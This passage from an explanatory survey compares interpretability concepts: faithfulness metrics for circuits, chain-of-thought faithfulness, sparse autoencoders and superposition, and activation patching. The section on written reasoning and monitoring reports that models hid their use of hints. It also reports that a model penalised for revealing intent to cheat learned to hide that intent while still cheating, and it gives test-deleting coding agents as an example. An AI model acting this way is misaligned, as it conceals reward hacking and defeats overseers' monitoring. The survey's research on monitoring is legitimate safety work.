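Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the alternative weights were as informative as the original ones. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original attention weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The alternative weights did worse than the originals on three of four datasets. In a separate test, a network that had to weight all words equally classified news articles almost as well as one with normal attention. They dropped tasks like this from the comparison because attention was unnecessary for them.

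These experiments weaken the argument that attention weights are arbitrary, because they show that the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. They don't show that the original network relied on those words, since weights supplied by a careful human reader might also have helped the simple network.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that both sides were asking whether attention identifies the input words most important to a prediction, and recommended saliency methods, which exist for this purpose. By contrast, mechanistic researchers usually use attention weights to learn where a particular head gets its information. Wang and colleagues, who cite Jain and Wallace as a warning, did not rely on the weights alone in their study of indirect objects. They found that name mover heads give the correct name an average weight of 0.59.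 To see what the heads do with a name, they examined what each head writes to the residual stream. All three name movers copied the name they attended to in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Fidelity and other neighbouring terms

Explainable AI (XAI) has a separate word, "fidelity", for how closely an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. If a decision tree agrees with a neural network on 95 of 100 loan applications, its fidelity is 95%, even if the tree uses income and the network uses postcodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes measuring a circuit's faithfulness through the fidelity of the ablated model. Circuit researchers' "faithfulness" is therefore closer to XAI's fidelity than to NLP's faithfulness. Inferring NLP's faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that models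 with the same predictions reason in the same way.

The word has two other meanings unrelated to explaining networks. A summary is faithful if it makes only claims that the original text supports. In causal discovery, which infers causes from statistical data, faithfulness is the assumption that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so. If a drug raised blood pressure in one way and lowered it by exactly the same amount in another, the data might show no relation between the drug and blood pressure, and the assumption would fail.

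### Scoring a circuit

Let m be a measure of performance, such as how much higher a model scores "Mary" than "John". Let M be the full model, C the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. The simplest measure of faithfulness is the difference

$$|m(M) - m(C)|$$

which is 0 for a perfect circuit. Wang and colleagues used it for their indirect-object circuit. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

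Many later papers use a ratio instead:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

This is 1 for a circuit that matches the model and 0 for a circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the fully ablated model 0.5. The difference is 0.7, and the ratio is

$$\frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.80$$

Now suppose we test the same circuit with another kind of ablation, such as setting outputs to zero instead of to an average. The full model still scores 4.0, but the circuit scores 2.2 and the fully ablated model 0.2. The difference is now 1.8, and the ratio is

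$$\frac{2.2 - 0.2}{4.0 - 0.2} \approx 0.53$$

The circuit has not changed, but its faithfulness has fallen from 0.80 to 0.53.

Other papers, including *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), define faithfulness with KL divergence, and the latter also uses accuracy. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A circuit could favor "Mary" over "John" by the right margin and still have a high KL divergence, for example because it makes "the" the most likely next word.

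The related term "complete" also has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it behaves like the full model no matter which parts we remove from both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a circuit complete if removing it from the model does as much damage as removing everything. On that paper's scales, a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

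In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the components that help a model do a task, and the other is to find every component that affects how it does the task, including harmful ones. Negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the correct name, matter only for the second goal. A circuit without such heads might score 4.7 where the full model scores 4.0. Subtracting a floor of 0.5 from both scores gives a ratio of 4.2/3.5 = 1.2. That is an excellent result if the goal is to find helpful components, but an error of 0.2 if the goal is to reproduce the model's behaviour.

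Mueller and colleagues therefore replaced faithfulness with two scores. Let f(k) be the ratio for the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the model's connections. The scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit performs better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any deviation from the full model, so its best value is 0. Mueller and colleagues estimate both from circuits of ten sizes, which also prevents a method from looking good because its inventors reported only the most favourable size.

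### Varying the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested how much the 87% depended on Wang and colleagues' choices. The original test ablated whole attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences, and it treated a head as part of the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of averages generally lowered it, as did ignoring the positions.

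Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at specific positions, so a test that ablates connections at specific positions fits their hypothesis best. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the circuit usually gave the correct name a wider margin over the incorrect one than the full model did.

Even the order of averaging and calculating percentages affected the result. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 2 and 1.5. Averaging the scores first shows the circuit recovering 1.75/2.5 = 70% of the model's performance. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 150%)/2 = 100%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model on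 average but not on many individual prompts, a few of which gave percentages in the tens of thousands.

The order of the names also affected the circuit's score, which was higher on prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" than on the same prompts with the first two names swapped. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a similar pattern for circuits found automatically in GPT-2. A circuit found on one name order scored 0.12 on that order and −0.25 on the other. A circuit found on the second order scored 0.20 on the first and −0.12 on the second.

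Miller and colleagues argue that different kinds of ablation measure different things, so the differences between scores are not just noise. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its attention heads uses the position of each character. This information is the same for every input, so replacing an activation with one from another input leaves it intact, while setting the activation to zero destroys it. The connection that carries it is therefore part of the correct circuit when activations are set to zero, but not when they are replaced. Three methods for finding circuits automatically had appeared to make mistakes on this model. Once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly.

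In their words, "The ablation partly determines the task." If we set everything outside the indirect-object circuit to zero, the circuit has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. If we instead replace everything outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, the averages already contain the information that a name is due, and the circuit only has to predict whether it is Mary or John. Neither test is wrong, but a circuit that passes one may fail the other.

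A circuit whose score is closer to the full model's is not always a better explanation. The smaller indirect-object circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative name mover heads, had a score only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Yet the smaller circuit did worse on the completeness test.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Developers hope that people can check this text for mistakes or bad intentions. This works only if the text reflects what influenced the answer.

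Two studies from 2023 introduced most of the tests now in use. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, and recorded whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

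The two tests measure different things. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question but switches to C when the prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is C. If its reasoning works through some chemistry without mentioning the professor, the model fails Turpin's test. It could still pass Lanham's if inserting a mistake into the chemistry would have changed the answer. Conversely, a model could pass Turpin's test and fail Lanham's if its reasoning attributes the answer to the professor's remark but then adds several steps of chemistry that don't affect the answer.

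Most later studies follow Turpin's approach and report an acknowledgement rate:

$$\frac{\text{answers that a hint changed and whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{answers that a hint changed}}$$

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other language models do.

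Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed their answers, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and was only 35.5% for consistency hints and 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone else's opinion. Young cites another study in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

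Acknowledgement rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention, just as a circuit's score depends on the test used. Young had previously applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 responses and obtained overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Young also searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and mostly state a result. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

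### Faithful reasoning and useful monitoring

People who monitor AI systems need to catch particular problems, such as a coding agent that makes its tests pass by deleting them, and they may not need reasoning that is faithful in every respect to do so. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that neither faithfulness nor monitorability is evidence of the other. They call a reasoning step mechanistically faithful if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding contributes to the output. They call a behaviour monitorable if a monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline.

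Li and colleagues first studied models that check code for security flaws. Probes could detect from the activations whether the reasoning contained a step such as identifying a vulnerability. This was weak evidence of faithfulness, because the model was processing the text of its own reasoning at the time, and classifiers given only that text did about as well. They therefore removed the direction that one probe had found. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

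They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and asked whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main model, the jury was right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". In one case, the model had claimed that null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the first null character. The jury had the information it needed but couldn't evaluate the argument, so more faithful reasoning would not have helped.

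In their other study, models answered factual questions that came with a hint from an authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed because of the hint, but so could a rule that looked only at the final answers. Li and colleagues tried seven ways to find a compact mechanism inside the model that caused the change, and none worked. The study shows that a monitor can succeed when nobody has established whether the reasoning is faithful, though it does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

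Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating, so someone who read only the reasoning could have thought its behaviour had improved. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against applying strong pressure of this kind to a model's written reasoning.

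### Translating activations into text

A model's written reasoning may leave things out, so one alternative is to read its activations directly. Barez and colleagues survey several tools that turn activations into text. Patchscopes uses the language model itself, typically by inserting an activation into a new prompt that asks the model to describe it. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Such a tool might report that a classifier has detected sarcasm in a film review.

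These reports raise the same problem as older systems that generated written rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the example of a text generator trained on human explanations of a model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles human explanations, so it may produce plausible text whether or not that text is true of the model. An activation-to-text tool at least has access to the model's internal state. But activations also carry a lot of information about the input, so the tool could recover what the review says and infer from that alone that a model would notice its sarcasm.

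Li and colleagues' controls suggest how to check this. Researchers could test whether the tool outperforms a language model that is given only the review, which would show whether the tool gets any information from the activations that it could not get from the text. They could also remove from the activations whatever the tool describes as sarcasm and see whether the classifier's output changes, which would show whether the classifier uses it.

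### One ideal or several properties

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed a stricter notion, explanatory faithfulness, that would bring circuit research closer to the NLP sense. They call the property that Wang and colleagues measured "behavioural faithfulness", because it compares only outputs. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if it also predicts the activations at every layer. If $x_i$ is the model's activation at layer i and $s_i$ is the activation that the explanation predicts, we need

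$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for every layer } i$$

across the inputs of interest. Suppose someone claims that a network computes XOR by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The explanation then predicts that the network's hidden layers contain the results of those two checks. If the network uses another method, the explanation can get every output right and still fail.

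This definition gives "how the model reached its output" a definite meaning, but it does not cover every use of "faithfulness". It cannot score a list of highlighted words, because the list predicts no activations, and written reasoning doesn't normally predict them either. A complete copy of the network would match perfectly without explaining anything, so the definition must also require explanations to be simple enough to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has only one ideal internal explanation to match. Méloux and colleagues' findings cast doubt on this, because two different algorithms both passed causal tests on the XOR network they studied.

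Researchers in all these traditions want explanations that reflect what happens inside a model. The cases suggest, however, that their three scores measure separate properties, and that better measurement would not bring them into agreement. A circuit can reproduce a model's output perfectly through a different computation, and a model's stated reasoning about chemistry can be perfectly accurate but omit a professor's opinion that changed its answer. Evidence for one property is therefore at most weak evidence for another.

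| Explanation | Test it can pass | Test it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting "not" and "bad" in a review | Erasure: the probability changes when the words are gone | Explanatory faithfulness: it says nothing about how the model combines them |
| The smaller indirect-object circuit | Output: its score is within 0.1 of the model's | Completeness: it responds differently when heads are removed |
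| An XOR explanation with the wrong algorithm | Output: it is right for every input | Explanatory faithfulness: the hidden layers hold other values |
| Reasoning that admits following the professor, then adds chemistry | Acknowledgement: it mentions the hint | Dependence: changing the chemistry does not change the answer |
| A sound-looking but mistaken security analysis | Mechanistic faithfulness: the model may really have relied on it | Monitorability: the jury does not notice the mistake |

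## Superposition and sparse autoencoders beside older work on distributed and sparse representations

According to the superposition hypothesis, a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Mechanistic researchers proposed it to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and they train sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features. Much of this work has older counterparts. Computer scientists described concepts as spread over many units in the 1980s, neuroscientists broke images down into a few elements from a large dictionary in the 1990s, and NLP researchers did the same with word vectors in the 2010s. In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that mechanistic researchers had largely renamed a problem that others already studied as "entanglement".

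### Distributed representations

A distributed representation spreads each concept over several units and uses each unit for several concepts. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a neural network could learn such representations, and Barez and colleagues point out that the network's neurons encoded interpretable features of the concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea that one neuron might respond to several features back to a 1981 text by Hinton, and adds that neuroscientists call this "mixed selectivity".

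The word "distributed" has two meanings, which Elhage and colleagues illustrate with 16 items that combine four shapes and four colours. If each neuron is either on or off, a local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as red triangles. A second code uses eight neurons, four for the shapes and four for the colours. A third numbers the items in binary and needs four neurons, because 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. The eight-neuron code is distributed because it represents independent properties separately, and the four-neuron code is distributed because it represents more items than it has neurons.

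Only the four-neuron code resembles superposition. Simon Thorpe studied such codes in 1989 under the name "distributed coding". They work best when items appear one at a time. If items 3 (0011) and 5 (0101) appear together and the network turns on every neuron that is on in either code, the result is 0111, the code for item 7.

### Sparse coding of images and words

Sparse coding describes each input as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to natural images, and the entries it found were surprisingly similar to the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. If x is the input, the columns of D are the dictionary entries and a lists how strongly each entry is present, the usual method minimises

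$$\|x - Da\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the strengths, weighted by λ. The dictionary normally has more entries than x has dimensions, so many combinations reproduce x equally well, and the penalty favours those that use few entries.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied this objective to word vectors, the lists of numbers with which NLP systems represent words. They turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which 91% were zeros. They also added a small penalty on the size of the dictionary entries. Without it, the method could lower the objective by halving every strength and doubling every entry, which would not make the vectors any sparser. Developers of sparse autoencoders usually prevent this by fixing the length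 of each entry at 1.

To test whether people could make sense of the new dimensions, Faruqui and colleagues showed judges the four words that scored highest on a dimension and an intruder. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". The judges identified the intruder 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% of the time for the sparse ones.

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) replaced the separate optimisation for each word with a sparse autoencoder trained on 15,000 words. On vectors from GloVe, a standard method, judges found the intruder 23% of the time for the original dimensions, 28% for those made with Faruqui's method and 68% for those from the autoencoder. Guessing would give 20%. Faruqui's method probably did so much worse here than in Faruqui and colleagues' own test partly because the two teams chose dimensions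 differently. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 with the highest variance for each kind of vector, while Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 of 1,000, chosen at random.

A standard word vector has to cover every meaning of a word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that it is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have, with weights that reflect how common each sense is. If "tie" refers to clothing in three-quarters of its uses and to a drawn match in the rest, then

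$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.75\,v_{\text{clothing}} + 0.25\,v_{\text{match}}$$

They tested this by merging pairs of randomly chosen words into artificial words with two known senses. With 1,000 pairs, GloVe's vectors for the artificial words had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted sums.

Arora and colleagues then used sparse coding to find the senses of real words. They approximated each 300-dimensional word vector as a weighted sum of at most five "atoms of discourse", drawn from a set of about 2,000. One atom for "tie" was close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "goalless", and another to "wires" and "cables". They called this summing of senses "linear superposition", and Elhage and colleagues cite their work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. Superposition in the newer sense refers to the 2,000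 atoms sharing 300 dimensions, rather than to the sum of senses for "tie", which is possible in a space of any size.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied sparse coding to the activations of Google's BERT transformer, using one dictionary for all layers, and presented this as a tool for visualising what the model represents. One dictionary entry responded to "left" as a verb, as in "all the troops had left", but not as in "left hand". In layer 4, this entry's strength alone identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (96.3%). Another entry responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

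### Disentanglement

Another line of research starts from the causes of the data. A photograph depends on the light and on the shapes and materials of the objects, and these interact, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wanted networks to "disentangle the factors of variation", which means representing each cause separately. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses the example of a face. The person's identity and expression are entangled in the pixels, and a system that recognises expressions has to separate them.

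Bengio and colleagues distinguished disentanglement from invariance, which means discarding information that a task does not need. They preferred to keep nearly all the information, since a later task might need the person's identity. They also listed sparsity, crediting Olshausen and Field, among the assumptions that could help a network find the factors, so their review had already connected disentanglement with sparse coding.

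In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can disentangle factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. In their experiments, they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

### Three features in two dimensions

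The newer line began with individual neurons in image classifiers. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues described "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to several types of feature, and one of their examples responded to unrelated things. In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested superposition as an explanation for such polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues then trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and recover it:

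$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a constant for each feature that the network learns.

Suppose a network has to store three features in two dimensions. The best it can do, if they are equally important and equally rare, is to space their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad W_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad W_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

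Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network reads out a feature by projecting h onto that feature's direction. We can leave out b to keep the numbers simple.

If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both active with a strength of 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the output has the right features active, but at half their strength. If the second feature's strength is only 0.4 while the first stays at 1, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU removes the second feature. If all three features have a strength of 1, they cancel out, and h is the same as if none were active.

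Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is independently active on 5% of inputs, about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of all inputs, the figure is 57%.

When features were always active, the trained networks kept only as many as they had dimensions and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then as triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Without the ReLU, networks never used superposition, because they could not remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to their toy model, but they expect real networks to use superposition too.

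They also borrowed a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. If each of n features is active with probability p, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to

$$n\,p\,\log\frac{1}{p}$$

For a given p, doubling the number of dimensions can at most roughly double the number of features. Rarer features take up less room.

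### Training a sparse autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues saw sparse coding as the most natural mathematical way to find features in superposition. Sparse autoencoders put this into practice for language models:

1. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at one point in the network.
2. An encoder multiplies each activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU. This gives the strengths a of the dictionary latents.
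3. A decoder multiplies a by the dictionary D, which gives a reconstruction of x.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths.

The objective is the same as in classical sparse coding, apart from details such as a constant added to the reconstruction, but the methods differ in how they find a. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, even after it has learned the dictionary, whereas an autoencoder learns one encoder and applies it to each input in a single step. Barez and colleagues explain that solving for each input separately is too slow for modern language models.

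The shortcut can make the answer worse. Suppose the dictionary has the three directions at 120 degrees, and the first two features are active with a strength of 1 each. An encoder that uses the same directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Classical sparse coding with λ = 0.1 and no negative strengths gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0. It gets closer because it tries combinations of features and compares the results with the input. No encoder that uses only one multiplication and a ReLU gives the right strengths for every input with one or two active features.

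In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) list this gap as one of several reasons an autoencoder may miss a feature. They add that closing the gap would not prove that the dictionary contains the right features.

Even the classical answer is 0.9 instead of 1, because the penalty is lower for smaller strengths. This shrinkage led researchers to try other designs, including TopK, which needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test on artificial data with 128 true features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents per input but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Arora and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with word vectors, where allowing more atoms per word often added atoms that did not correspond to any sense.

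In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 latents, many of them much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024 teams at Anthropic and OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders with millions of latents on the production models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. These results are consistent with superposition but do not prove it. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary learning (which includes sparse autoencoders) can find interpretable features even without superposition. They still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

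### The entanglement argument

Casper argued from the order of events that much of the work on polysemanticity and superposition was less novel than it seemed. Bengio and colleagues had written in 2012 that representations can entangle the factors behind the data, and Arora and colleagues had described polysemous words and superposition in 2016. The 2020 article by Olah and colleagues used similar terms but mentioned the research on entanglement only briefly, without citing any of it. Casper also concluded that the new vocabulary might have isolated two groups working on the same problem.

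He also gave the example of an activation function that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each is easier to interpret. The image classifier AlexNet had used a form of competition between neurons ten years earlier, and research on disentanglement had produced other versions.

Casper is right that "entangled" and "polysemantic" can describe the same situation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features by the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's value depends on both features, so one researcher might call the neurons polysemantic and another might call the features entangled. This layer has no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features perfectly, even when both are active. A layer that represented three features in two dimensions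 would have superposition, because no rotation could give each feature its own axis.

Research on disentanglement usually deals with problems that a better choice of axes could solve. According to Locatello and colleagues, its key idea is that "a few explanatory factors" generate the data, and the typical aim is to give each factor its own dimension. The term "superposition", unlike "entanglement", implies that there are more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this excess of features might explain why disentanglement is difficult, since a model may depend on too many rare features for each to have its own dimension.

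Polysemanticity and superposition also differ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Some neurons still responded to several features. The random starting weights had happened to favour the same neuron for more than one feature, and training did not always separate those features. A list of what a neuron responds to therefore cannot show whether superposition is the cause. Researchers would also have to show that the features have overlapping directions and can be recovered from the activations.

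Ordinary ambiguity is another possible cause. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may look polysemantic when it is only tracking the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated such a neuron shared a word form. In sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active latents in each layer did not distinguish between senses of the same word. The proportion was nearly the same in a dictionary four times as large, so a lack of latents is probably not the reason. Arora and colleagues had studied this kind of ambiguity, so the connection between their work and measuring polysemanticity goes beyond similar terms.

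The complaint about citations fits the 2020 article much better than the 2022 one. In the 2022 article, Elhage and colleagues discussed disentanglement, compressed sensing, sparse coding and neuroscience at length, and Casper acknowledged that they had been more thorough. Others replied to Casper that research groups often use different names for similar ideas, and that this is a problem only if it causes confusion or wasted effort. Casper answered that the terminology had confused him, and that disentanglement researchers, unlike the safety community, had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks.

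### What was new and what might have been quicker

| Idea | Older work | What the newer work added |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to unrelated things | Discussed in 1981 and observed in image classifiers by 2016 | Superposition as a possible cause (2020) |
| More items than units | Dense codes (1989), word senses (2016) and compressed sensing | Networks that learn superposition in training, and the conditions under which they do (2022) |
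| Sparse dictionaries for learned vectors | Word vectors (2015) and BERT (2021) | Dictionaries with millions of latents, and tests of whether changing a latent changes the output (2023–24) |
| A learned encoder for sparse coding | A 2008 method called Predictive Sparse Decomposition, and *SPINE* for word vectors (2017) | Use on the activations of large language models |

Reading more of the older work would probably have saved little effort on superposition. That work suggested that networks might store features in superposition, but someone still had to show that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues showed this using the existing mathematics.

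The case for wasted effort is stronger for sparse autoencoders. The early ones for language models penalized the sum of strengths, and their developers later looked for alternatives. Subramanian and colleagues had already found in 2017 that this penalty gave less coherent dimensions than their own at the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders that keep only the k strongest units, as TopK does, date from 2014. Someone who began with those papers might have skipped a round of designs, although methods that work on 15,000 word vectors do not always work on billions of activations.

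In earlier work, Arora and colleagues ran sparse coding several times from different random starting points and chose a dictionary size at which most atoms reappeared. The same check on the first large autoencoders would have shown users sooner that many latents depend on the random seed. The proof by Locatello and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for concern, since it implies that what a sparse autoencoder finds depends partly on what its designers assumed. It does not rule out the method, because sparsity is an assumption of the kind the proof requires.

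## Activation patching beside causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a neural network into another and measures how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use it to find out which components matter for a task, and some automated methods for finding circuits depend on it. In 2020, NLP researchers published the same operation under two other names, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists both as alternative names, along with "causal tracing" and "resample ablation". Some of these names refer to the same experiment, but others come with definitions or tests that a simple patching experiment does not include.

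### Copying one activation

Suppose we want to know how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A patching experiment has four steps:

1. Choose an altered prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and a score, such as how much higher the model rates "Rome" than "Paris".
2. Run the model on the original (clean) prompt and save its activations. The score is 3.0.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt. The score is −1.0, because the model now prefers "Paris".
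4. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run, and let the later layers continue from there. The score is now 2.0.

The component restores this share of the gap between the two prompts:

$$\frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Researchers repeat the last step for every component they want to test. The shares need not add up to 1. For example, if a later component passes on an earlier one's output, patching either one alone can close three-quarters of the gap.

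The altered prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, whereas translating it into Italian locates components that track the language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates components that determine which fact the model retrieves. Patching a component that does the same thing on both prompts will have no effect, even if the model could not answer without that component.

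The direction of copying also matters. Copying from the clean run into the altered run, as above, is called denoising and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the altered run into the clean run is called noising and tests whether the component is necessary. Suppose the model gets the right answer only if components A and B both have their clean values. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still altered, but noising A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A alone has no effect.

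This makes a negative result easy to misread. Component A may hold half of the relevant information and have no effect without component B. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts mechanistic techniques for non-experts, says that if copying an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else, but that would be wrong in this case.

### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Aspirin is then a mediator, and the analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that comes through aspirin from the rest.

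In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2 as mediators between a prompt and the model's output. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1.

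Let $y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})$ be the result when the prompt contains "man" but the mediator z keeps the value it had for "nurse". The three effects are

$$\text{total} = y(\text{man}, z_{\text{man}}) - y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})$$

$$\text{direct} = y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}}) - y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})$$

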